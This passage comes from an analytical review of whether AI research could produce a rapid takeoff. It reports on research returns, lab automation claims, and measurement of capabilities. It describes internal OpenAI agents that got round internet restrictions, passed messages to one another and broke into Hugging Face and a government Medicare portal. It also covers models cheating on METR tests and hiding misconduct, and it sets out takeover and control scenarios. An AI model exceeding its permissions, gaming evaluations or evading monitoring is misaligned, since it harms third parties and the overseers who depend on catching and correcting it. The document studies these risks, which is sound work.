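To measure efficiency gains, Tadepalli pooled four estimates of how fast the compute AI software needs for a given result is falling. The most relevant estimate uses the prices of openly available models that reach a given score on a test of graduate-level science questions. After subtracting the effect of better hardware, it implies that the compute needed to run such a model fell 3.2-fold a year. The pooled estimate is about 2.5-fold a year. Staff numbers at leading laboratories, his measure of research effort, grew about 2.4-fold a year, though he measured this over a different period. Comparing the two growth rates gives efficiency returns of 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. At the central estimate, each doubling of cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly more than the 2 times needed to keep up the pace.

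Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli used METR's time horizon instead, and assumed an AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none longer. From the lengths of 96 METR tasks, he estimated that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that only people could still do. The horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributed 46% of its growth to better software and the rest to more training compute. This gives capability returns of 3.45, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

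He then ran 200,000 simulations, drawing each input at random from a range of plausible values.

| Result | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both returns above 1 (an explosion) | 49% |
| Capability returns above 1, efficiency returns too low | 37% |
| Efficiency returns above 1, capability returns too low | 7% |
| Both too low | 7% |

The median capability returns in the simulations were only 2.01. The central estimate of 3.45 is higher because two of its inputs, the lengths of research tasks and how well one task can replace another, are on the favourable side of their ranges.

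Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because the share depends on the ranges he chose to cover the published evidence. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. A more reliable finding is that efficiency is the more likely obstacle, since efficiency returns were the lower of the two in 80% of the simulations.

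### How fast would these returns be?

If returns are just above 1, progress meets the definition of an explosion but accelerates very little. The table applies Eth and Davidson's formula to several values of returns, assuming that AI does all the research and the first doubling of software takes a month. The values include Tadepalli's central estimate for efficiency (1.07), the ends of its interval (0.45 and 2.52), and the estimate for image recognition (1.4).

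| Returns | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 2.3 times | About 300 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 times | About 4.5 years |
| 1 | The same | 10 months |
| 1.07 | 0.96 times | About 8 months |
| 1.4 | 0.82 times | About 5 months |
| 2.52 | 0.66 times | About 3 months |

Growth is exponential with returns of 1 and explosive with returns of 1.07, but the two cases reach a thousandfold gain only two months apart. The length of the first doubling matters more. If it takes six months, a thousandfold gain takes about four years with returns of 1.07.

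Eth and Davidson estimated in 2025 that software efficiency was doubling about every six months. They guessed that the doubling time might fall to a month or two once the equivalent of millions of top researchers were working on software. A single jump like this could make a takeoff hard, as in Ord's example of a constant tenfold speed-up. Even with returns of 0.7, their example of a fizzle, software would improve about thirtyfold in a little under a year if the first doubling took a month.

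### Compute for training and experiments

The only compute in Tadepalli's model is the inference compute that runs the automated researchers. The model leaves out the experiment bottleneck. It also leaves out training compute, although some improvements, like the transformer, are worth much more in large training runs than in small ones.

One of Tadepalli's four efficiency estimates shows how much this could matter. It comes from researchers who retrained older language-model designs with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but a factor of 2,700 came from changes whose benefit depended on the scale of training, leaving only a 2.6-fold gain that would have helped at any scale. If Tadepalli had used this estimate alone, efficiency returns would have been about 0.1, far too low for an explosion.

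Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme version of the problem, in which better algorithms help only as long as there is enough training compute to exploit them. If compute were held fixed, AI would stop improving, no matter how good its algorithms became. However, they also suggest that researchers may have found so many improvements suited to large training runs because companies kept making the runs larger. A company that could no longer enlarge its runs would have more reason to look for other kinds of improvements.

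Other omissions could make an explosion more likely than the simulations suggest. Tadepalli's model treats an AI that chooses research directions better than any human only as more efficient at that one task, so it can't represent an explosion driven by superhuman research judgement, or what happens if AI automates research completely. Its data also cover different periods, with staff growth measured largely since late 2022 and model prices from April 2024 to November 2025.

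### Is the loop self-sustaining now?

Tadepalli's model shows what past rates of progress would lead to in the long run. Cunningham and colleagues also tested whether the loop already sustains itself. They measured AI progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score, and asked how much extra research a laboratory gets when its AI's score rises by one point.

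Their estimates imply that each doubling of software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. They also assume that software efficiency and research effort have both been growing about threefold a year, so efficiency has doubled once for each doubling of effort. For the loop to sustain itself, a gain of 4.5 points therefore has to roughly double research effort, which is about 15% more research per point. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to increase the research Anthropic gets done by about 15%.

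One estimate of how much AI adds starts from February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding tool Claude Code. Studies at the time had not shown conclusively that AI made engineers more productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic staff have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. A gain of 15% per point would have made staff more than nine times as productive.

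Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high, because staff estimated it themselves. They also cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported becoming 1.4 to 2 times as productive. A twofold gain would be only about 4% per point. Gains in individual productivity also tend to be larger than the resulting gain in research, which depends on compute as well as labour.

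But an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise in the effect per point. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first ten points made staff 1.5 times as productive and the last six raised that to four times. The early points would have added about 4% each and the recent ones about 18% each, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect per point is probably increasing.

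The threshold is uncertain too. They cite one estimate that software efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. If that is right and research effort grew as they assume, the threshold falls to about 7%, which the 9% estimate would exceed. Their conclusion that the loop isn't yet self-sustaining therefore depends on figures that could easily be wrong by a factor of two. In a note published by METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

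This finding is consistent with Tadepalli's, since both put the returns to research on software efficiency at about 1. The two analyses then address different questions. A loop that is too weak while AI makes staff somewhat more productive could become strong enough once AI can do most of the tasks itself.

### What the laboratories report

Figures reported by the AI companies themselves show a rapid increase in the use of AI for research. *RSI Is the New AGI* cites Anthropic's claims that Claude writes 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before the preview release of Claude Code, and that code output per person is eight times as high. Cunningham and colleagues cite two more signs that feedback is getting stronger. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Anthropic compared AI and human decisions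 about what to do next in AI research, and its Mythos Preview model did better than the humans 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for its 2025 models.

Anthropic has also tried to measure automation across all its research. According to Tadepalli, the company divided the work of developing its models into 378 categories, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and rated how far AI had automated it. By this index, which Anthropic published in September 2026, Claude led under 1% of the work in February and 26% in August. People still supervised this work. The index is also self-reported, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. It published only overall shares, so outsiders can't check the ratings for individual categories.

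The same company reports a much smaller effect on the pace of progress. In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes the model's testing, it found no sustained twofold acceleration. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines recursive self-improvement as AI designing and developing its successor entirely by itself. It says that "we are not there yet" and that the outcome is not inevitable.

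OpenAI's evidence is also mostly about how much researchers use AI. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI said that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern", able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work and set the priorities. A chart of OpenAI's figures posted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026) shows the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. Willison guesses that the steepest part began when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. The spending shows that researchers find the agents useful, but it doesn't measure how much sooner the next model will arrive. The technologist Ramez Naam, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks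 as flat.

Outside measures of AI progress do not clearly show a speedup from automated research. Epoch AI found that growth in the best score on its index sped up by 90% in April 2024, roughly when developers began to focus on reasoning models. Claude did not lead even 1% of Anthropic's research until almost two years later, so automated research is unlikely to explain the change. A later Epoch estimate puts growth at about 14 points a year from September 2024 to September 2026, with no second acceleration as Anthropic's automation index rose. But that index rose over only six months, and research done in August may not affect a released model until much later.

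The most recent estimate comes from METR, which examined Anthropic's internal data between August and October 2026. According to a secondhand summary by Globaia, METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Its best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up in October, mainly by helping human researchers. It found that AI working on its own could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training.

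If METR is right, AI has already greatly sped up work at one company. But a doubled pace doesn't show that the feedback loop sustains itself, since a laboratory that adopts a useful tool may work twice as fast from then on without speeding up any further.

### Why automated work may not speed up progress

If AI did 26% of a laboratory's work instantly, research would go at most 1.35 times as fast, by the same arithmetic as Thorstad's tenfold limit. Under Tadepalli's more generous assumption that extra work on some tasks can partly replace work on others, unlimited AI labour would raise the limit to about 2.2 times. The real gain should be smaller than either limit, since AI labour is limited and Claude's work still takes up supervisors' time.

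The share of code written by AI is even less informative. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guesses in a post that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of the code, because AI makes it easy to produce large amounts of low-value code. A reader of the blog adds that AI changes what work a company does. If a team that used to run ten important experiments a month now also has AI run 90 minor ones, AI does 90% of the team's experiments, but the important ones go no faster than before.

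AI may also do the easy part of the work and then stall. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples but can reach only up to a certain height. The harvest jumps at first, because the robot quickly strips the lower branches. After that, the harvest depends on how fast people can pick the higher apples, until somebody builds a taller robot.

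METR tested AI agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. By then, 82 improvements had made training 33 times as fast, and the easy gains were gone. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve an already highly optimised version. The Decoder reports METR's very uncertain estimate that each further 1% of speed cost about $2,500 in human work, so $10,000 would buy about 4%. Agents have made only small contributions so far. Most of the human time had gone into ideas that failed, which may be partly why progress at this stage is so expensive.

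These reasons for a weak effect today could fade quickly as AI takes over the remaining tasks. If the work still done by people sets the limit, raising AI's share of the work from 26% to 34% raises the maximum speed-up only from 1.35 to about 1.5 times, while the same eight-point increase from 90% to 98% raises it from 10 to 50 times. A laboratory could therefore automate most of its research and see only a modest acceleration, then speed up enormously as AI learned the last few tasks, unless a shortage of compute held it back. Anyone who waits for a dramatic rise in the pace before responding may not see one until very little human work is left.

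## Is control getting harder as systems advance?

The staged argument for a hard takeoff assumes that AI gets harder to control at each stage. AI already helps with much of the research at leading companies, so there is now a record to check this against. To control a system, people have to know what it can do, notice when it misbehaves, and correct it before it does much harm. AI's abilities clearly became harder to measure between 2025 and 2026. There is weaker evidence that people are getting worse at noticing and correcting misbehaviour, because most delays so far happened when organisations were slow to act on what they could see.

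### Measuring what AI can do

METR can estimate a model's time horizon only if its test includes tasks too hard for the model, because the failures show where the model's ability ends. In August 2025, GPT-5 had a horizon of about three hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that six months later, Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which left few failures to set an upper limit. METR estimated the model's horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours.

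Cheating made the next figures even less certain. METR considers it cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task. In June 2026, METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. The model's time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR treats these attempts.

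| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

Counting a cheated task as a failure underrates the model if it could have solved the task honestly, and otherwise counting it as a success overrates the model. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks it most needed. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, but it based this on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI supplied. *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, an AI-generated news article by Smith, gives a much smaller gap for an earlier model,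 with 5.7 hours if cheating counts as failure and 13 if it counts as success. If that is accurate, the highest estimate was about twice the lowest for the earlier model and more than 23 times the lowest for Sol.

METR responded with harder tests. Its update of 20 November 2026 added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Even so, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, still describe these capabilities as getting harder to measure. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The update came more than seven months after Lee described the problem, long enough for two doublings at that rate. Further updates will be more expensive, because timing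 a month-long task requires a person to work on it for a month. Estimating the length instead adds another source of error.

Outsiders also can't test models that companies keep private. The Indian Express reports in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that METR based its finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed on an 11-week investigation that drew on three unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that someone looking only at public models could have argued that there had been one jump and no lasting change of pace.

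Anthropic had promised extra precautions once AI sped up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. In August it said it didn't believe its models had reached that point. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic report for relying on a weak staff survey and for overlooking the possibility that research would speed up substantially before AI fully automated it. METR's later investigation shows that outsiders can still measure the pace of research if a company gives them access. But readers have to take much of the result on trust, because, as Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most convincing about AI's part in the speed-up. Such investigations also take time, and if the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows by about 60% in 11 weeks.

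### Warnings before the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI traces the behaviour back to May. On 8 May, an agent with an impossible task tried and failed to get round the restrictions on its internet access. Within days, agents were leaving messages for one another. On 26 May, an OpenAI team saw some of these messages and noticed agents using the internet without permission.

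A security alert on 27 June led staff to the test that caused it, but they decided they did not need to stop it. After another alert on 5 July, OpenAI took the compromised service offline that day and spent two days on repairs. The leaders in charge of handling incidents still did not understand how the agents were communicating. OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found another way onto the internet. They broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

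Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. A new alert on 19 July prompted an investigation, and on 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, highlights how OpenAI learned this. It asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials, and Hugging Face replied that it had already done so.

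People could still catch the agents. They saw signs of trouble on three occasions before the attack, and a company with better procedures could have stopped the tests in May or June. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) likewise points to gaps in monitoring and governance, and OpenAI admits that some early signs could have triggered an earlier response. Outsiders can't easily check the account of these early signs, because OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to review only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

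The failed repair is better evidence that control is getting harder. Staff closed the routes they knew about, but agents found a previously unknown one within about a day of the tests resuming. Better procedures would have given OpenAI more time but would not have revealed the next weakness.

### Fewer visible faults

METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's misconduct partly reassuring. The model's cheating and concealment were obvious enough for OpenAI to catch, which suggested that OpenAI would also catch more dangerous tendencies. METR partly credited OpenAI's practice of not training the model on how its written reasoning looks, since such training could encourage it to hide its intentions. METR added that it might worry more about a future model that showed far fewer faults, because that model might only have learned to avoid detection.

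OpenAI has since reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor, but Astra also looks much better behaved. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test, based on the Hugging Face incident, of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will exceed its permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards of the public version, did so 48% of the time, while Astra never did.

This may be a real improvement, since the test covers the model's actions as well as its written reasoning. But OpenAI both designed the test and reported the result, and METR had already seen Sol reason about the tests it was taking. A model that recognises a test may behave differently elsewhere. A fall in detected misbehaviour is therefore convincing only if monitoring is at least as good as before.

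### Delays and doubling times

Nobody noticed another intrusion while it was happening. On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a government portal for statistics on Medicare, the national health scheme. It read public and non-public files, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records. The company had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. It emailed the responsible agency on 10 September. OpenAI said it had spent the time since August validating and investigating the facts, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*.

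The email went to a public mailbox that staff checked once a day. They saw it after almost 36 hours, confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office heard about the incident on 19 September. The agency had rated it low-impact, which may explain the delay.

The table compares these delays with METR's latest doubling time for the time horizon, which is 3.6 months, or about 110 days. The time horizon is only a rough stand-in for the ability to break into computers, which may grow at a different rate.

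| Delay | Length | Growth in time horizon meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the Hugging Face intrusion to OpenAI tracing it | 9 days | 6% |
| OpenAI staff first seeing the behaviour to OpenAI tracing the attack | 55 days | About 40% |
| Medicare intrusion to OpenAI's record of it | Up to 55 days | About 40% |
| Medicare intrusion to OpenAI's email | 84 days | About 70% |
| OpenAI's email to the portal going offline | 5 days | 3% |

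Every delay was shorter than one doubling time, so people were responding to systems not much weaker than the newest ones. If the doubling time fell to a month, an 84-day delay would allow nearly sevenfold growth. Such long delays are not inevitable. In the Medicare case, the Australian government learned of the breach 84 days after it happened, and the agency took the portal offline only five days later.

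OpenAI also acted quickly once it understood what had happened in July. Early on 20 July, its staff removed 22 administrator accounts models had created. By 23 July they had reported that all work with that family of models was shut down, and on 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible. The company could still switch its model off, although it took until 29 July to find and shut down one more version. Clearing up after the model was harder. On 19 July, agents running on a different model had used material the earlier agents left behind to regain high-level access.

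Both intrusions came from internal agents that ran without the usual safeguards. OpenAI says the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the Hugging Face attack as unsafe. If so, the incidents are weaker evidence about AI in ordinary use, but they are directly relevant to a takeoff, because the loop that improves AI runs on internal models.

### Can defensive work speed up with capability?

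People might keep control of faster systems if AI also speeds up safety research. Since the July attack, OpenAI has used its own models to look for security weaknesses. The strongest evidence, though, concerns alignment. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, set AI agents to work on ten known failures, including deception, power seeking and sycophancy (here, giving in to a user's false belief).

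For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a way to train a small open model to behave better, and trained the model that way for about half an hour on one processor. A separate program then scored the result. A monitor rejected methods that used the test data or copied a stronger model's behaviour, and the evaluation disqualified methods that made the model significantly less capable.

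The agents reduced all ten failures. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 26% to 96% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one. They did worst on sycophancy and best on reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how people measure success. The best methods also worked on a test the agents never saw and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

The agents took an average of 6.4 hours to surpass the best ideas from 28 experienced human researchers. They cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a person. The comparison favored the agents, because the humans could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents typically tried more than 150 methods for each failure. But the ability to try that many methods is part of what makes automated research fast.

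A further experiment came closer to the situation in a takeoff, where each AI might have to help align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent 60 hours working to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that lacked most of its alignment training. It closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72% for the released version. Sonnet 5 scores 156 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and the early Opus model 158, so the experiment tested a very small step up in ability. Nobody has tested whether the improvement would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

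Half-hour experiments also make this kind of research unusually fast. One agent can run at most 96 of them in 48 hours, but only one if the failure being studied appears after a model has worked for two days. Chen and colleagues warn that alignment may therefore improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. As models take on longer tasks, more of their failures may be slow to appear.

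The agents also needed tests that people had already built for known failures. In its November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). So AI can already speed up the search for a fix once people know how to measure the problem, but there is little sign yet that it speeds up the discovery of new problems. Finding new problems matters more if each generation of models fails in new ways.

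Automated safety researchers need monitoring too. Chen and colleagues detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In about two-thirds of these, the AI only resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score, and none of the 39 became a reported method. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal it in its reasoning. Anthropic says this may not be true of future models, so automated safety research could become less trustworthy just as people come to depend on it more.

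### A trend, more use or more disclosure?

AI is getting harder to measure. METR's estimates became less certain as the models improved, and new tasks have only partly solved the problem. The incidents are harder to interpret. OpenAI calls the Hugging Face attack the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation, so there is no similar case from 2025 to compare its response with. Two intrusions by one company's agents, less than a month apart, can't show whether response times are getting longer.

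More disclosure explains part of the apparent rise. The Medicare breach is public only because OpenAI searched old runs for misbehaviour, and a company that never looked would have fewer known incidents. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that on 16 September OpenAI introduced a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour and published six cases at once. The number of known incidents jumped, but that doesn't show that models were behaving worse. The framework puts cases that affect outsiders on a "Slow Track", so some of the most serious ones may be published last.

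More use would also produce more incidents. Suppose a serious breach happens once in every billion runs. A company that goes from a hundred million runs a year to five billion should expect five breaches a year instead of one every ten years, even if its models behave as before. To tell whether behaviour is also getting worse, researchers need incident rates measured on the same tasks with equally good monitoring. The few published rates show different trends. The rate of cheating detected by METR reached a new high with Sol, while OpenAI's test found a large improvement from Sol to Astra.

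Greater use and disclosure can explain why there are more incidents, but not why they are more serious. The agents that attacked Hugging Face found several previously unknown security flaws and shared what they learned. Weaker models given the same impossible tasks might have tried just as persistently and failed, as the agent of 8 May did. A missed warning therefore does more harm when models are more capable, even if they misbehave no more often. In both intrusions, OpenAI took far longer to understand what its agents had done than to shut down the model or the portal afterwards. Understanding an incident will probably take even longer if models' reasoning becomes harder to monitor.

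## Does influence over the early stages carry over to the later ones?

People have the most influence over a takeoff while they still do most of the research. In the simplest growth models, a slowdown that ends early delays the later stages but leaves them just as fast, so it doesn't turn a hard takeoff into a soft one. To soften the later stages, people have to make early changes that are still in effect when those stages begin.

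### A slowdown that ends early

Suppose capability *A* follows the growth equation with a returns parameter of 2, so that d*A*/d*t* = *kA*². Going from *A*₁ to *A*₂ then takes (1/*A*₁ − 1/*A*₂)/*k* years. If *A* starts at 1 and *k* is 1 per year, *A* reaches 2 after half a year and infinity after one year.

Now suppose people halve *k* until *A* reaches 2, then return it to 1. The first stretch takes a year instead of half a year. The stretch from 2 onwards still takes half a year, because its length depends only on *A* and *k*, and both are then what they would have been without the slowdown. *A* therefore goes to infinity after 1.5 years. If people halve *k* permanently, the second stretch takes a year. If they instead lower the power from 2 to 1, *A* grows exponentially and never reaches infinity.

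| Change | Time from 1 to 2 | Time from 2 to 1,000 | *A* reaches infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 months | 6 months | After 1 year |
| *k* halved until *A* is 2 | 12 months | 6 months | After 1.5 years |
| *k* halved permanently | 12 months | 12 months | After 2 years |
| Power lowered to 1 once *A* is 2 | 6 months | About 6.2 years | Never |

The temporary slowdown adds six months, which may be valuable, but it doesn't give people more time to respond late in the process. A correction that takes three months must start before *A* reaches 4, because *A* is then only three months from infinity. That limit is the same with or without the early slowdown. Permanently halving *k* raises it to 8, as does cutting the response time to six weeks. People could therefore soften the last stage by using the six months to develop ways to respond faster.

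Even a permanent reduction in *k* causes most of its delay early. Halving *k* adds a year in total, but 90% of that year comes before *A* reaches 10. The stretch after 10 grows only from 36 days to 73. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, describes the same problem in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), for rules that hold research to a constant share of a company's compute. Such rules add most of the extra time at low capability, which the group calls "the opposite of what we want". It would rather slow down late, when mistakes are more dangerous and the AI is more useful for safety research.

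A limit on the feedback has more effect in the later stages. One of the group's options is to bar companies from using a model for AI research until nine months after it finished training. Each generation would then take at least nine months, so by Ord's argument capability could never become infinite, though it could still grow very fast.

This is a toy model. Nobody has shown that the power is 2, and real capability presumably has a ceiling. The model also assumes that the speed of progress depends only on capability, not on the date. That is doubtful because during a slowdown chip makers keep making chips, rivals keep working, and researchers keep learning. Some of these changes would make the later stages safer, and others would make them faster.

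### The aims of the first capable systems

An early choice could last especially long if AI systems pass it on when they build their successors. Ord warns that recursive self-improvement could let a single unaligned AI deliberately corrupt every AI after it. Good aims might also be passed on if each generation helps people align the next.

Small chances of failure would add up, though. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each generation has a 95% chance of passing on its aims intact. The chance that the original aims survive twenty generations is then 36%. With a 99.5% chance per generation, they would have a 90% chance of surviving. Getting the first system right is therefore enough only if the method for passing on its aims is also very reliable.

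A slower start would give people more time to check the first systems before handing research over to them. But nobody knows how well aims carry over to later systems, since Anthropic's alignment experiment tested only a single small step.

### Safety knowledge

Safety knowledge could also last. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan models it as a stock that lowers the risk from every later system. His scenario uses the AI Futures Project's guesses that a full-speed takeoff would last 18 months and carry a 75% chance that people irreversibly lose control. In this scenario, if a laboratory put all its compute into safety research, the risk at any given level of capability would halve every 2.9 months.

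That rate comes from fitting the model to the guesses, and Gan calls the productivity of safety research the paper's central unknown. Slowing down can do harm if the research adds nothing to safety knowledge. In one of his cases, a limit on research compute stretches the takeoff from 18 months to 30. Without any gain in safety knowledge, this raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the world spends longer with each dangerous system.

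The earliest safety research isn't necessarily the most useful. Gan also considers a version in which safety research gets more productive as AI improves and older knowledge gradually becomes obsolete. In that version, the best time to start a 12-month pause for safety research is about nine months into the 18-month takeoff. A pause at the beginning would produce less knowledge, and more of it would be out of date by the time the most dangerous systems arrived. However, the model doesn't include the possibility that people's ability to impose a pause also declines, which would make waiting risky.

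### Why agreements weaken

Monitoring set up early can remain in place for years, and inspectors who already know where the chips are don't have to start from nothing when AI becomes more dangerous. But an agreement can become less protective over time even if everybody obeys it.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) shows why with an example of two countries that pause AI development together, one six months behind the other. If the lagging country secretly resumed on the first day, it would take 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. But both countries keep adding compute during the pause, so the lagging country would catch up faster if it resumed later. After two years, it would need only 5.74 months, even though the gap in capability had not changed.

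The leader then has less time to discover a breakout and respond, so deterring one requires more monitoring. Eventually that monitoring costs more than a country gains from the agreement. In the example, this happens after 18.9 months. If the countries also do safety research together and can verify each other's part in it, the agreement can last 25.5 months. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement can last 31.8 months without the joint research. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement is not worth making.

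These dates depend on payoffs that Gan assumed, so they aren't forecasts. But the mechanism requires only that compute keeps growing while capability stays the same. An agreement can therefore carry over to the later stages only if the countries improve its monitoring as they add chips, or limit the number of chips. The pause between the United States and China that the AI Futures Project proposes in Plan A would have to last five years. As Rodriguez and Cox describe it, the plan includes a tradable cap on compute that limits growth to one doubling a year, and it lets the countries extend the pause indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved.

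### A soft takeoff with one winner

A takeoff may start with many competitors and end with few, even if it is soft. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Daniel Kokotajlo, 2019) accepts Christiano's description of the future as like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, and argues that one project might still gain the power to take over the world. People who expected a soft takeoff had often assumed that power would stay spread out, because the leader's rivals would always be only slightly behind.

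Kokotajlo concluded from military history that a thirty-year lead would have been decisive at several points in the last 300 years. For example, iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and he thought the Germany of 1939 could probably have defeated the entire world of 1910. If progress is 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be decisive.

No country managed to stay thirty years ahead during the Industrial Revolution. Britain tried to keep its technology at home, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled it out. Kokotajlo expected an AI project to do better, because a company can guard its secrets more easily than a whole economy can and would have to do so for only a few years. He pointed out that the Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still took four more years to build a bomb. He put the chance that one project would gain decisive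 power in such a takeoff at 30% or more.

He later withdrew a central part of the argument. He had assumed that the leader's advantage would tend to grow, but a lead in time usually shrinks when everyone speeds up. He still thought that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would be decisive if a project could keep it.

The lead Kokotajlo imagined was not far above the thirty-year threshold. In his 2019 scenario, the leading project is one year ahead at first and six months ahead midway through. If progress is 10 to 100 times as fast as the industrial pace, six months equal 5 to 50 years of industrial progress, so the lead reaches the threshold only if progress is at least 60 times as fast. Kokotajlo put the lead at 15 to 150 years, which implies a pace of 30 to 300 times. Whether this soft takeoff produces a single winner therefore depends heavily on the speed of progress.

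If one project did win, it might be the only one able to steer the later stages. Kokotajlo suggested that a project with an aligned AI could help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised projects instead of taking over. Its early lead would then let it control the pace of the later stages, but everyone else would have to trust the project.

### A soft start and a hard finish

A takeoff can start gradually and end very abruptly. In the scenario Gan uses for agreements, the takeoff needs about 15 months to reach the halfway point of its capability scale, but only three more to cover the other half. He also assumes that three quarters of the risk falls in those last three months.

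The abrupt part could be large. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) estimates a roughly 60% chance that, once AI fully automates AI research, the resulting explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one.

Issawiki considers which of the benefits Christiano expected from a slow takeoff would survive a hard finish. People would still learn well in advance that AI was going to transform the world, and governments would still have time to understand it and respond. Practice with safety methods might be worth less, because methods that controlled earlier systems may fail if the systems after the threshold work differently. Competition might not restrain the leader either, because its new system could be far better than anything its rivals had.

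Drexler, whom Issawiki quotes, thinks a fast takeoff would probably occur in a world "already far up the slope of a slow takeoff trajectory". He finds it extremely implausible that people would face high-level AI without first having weaker AI that could be decisive in the hands of a capable, well-funded group. If he is right, people would enter the fast takeoff with much better tools than they have today, which they could use, for example, to detect and repair security weaknesses. But one group might also have used those tools to gain power over everybody else before the fast takeoff began. The slow stage would then have determined who could influence the fast one, even if there was little time left to do so.

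### Early and soft, or late and sharp

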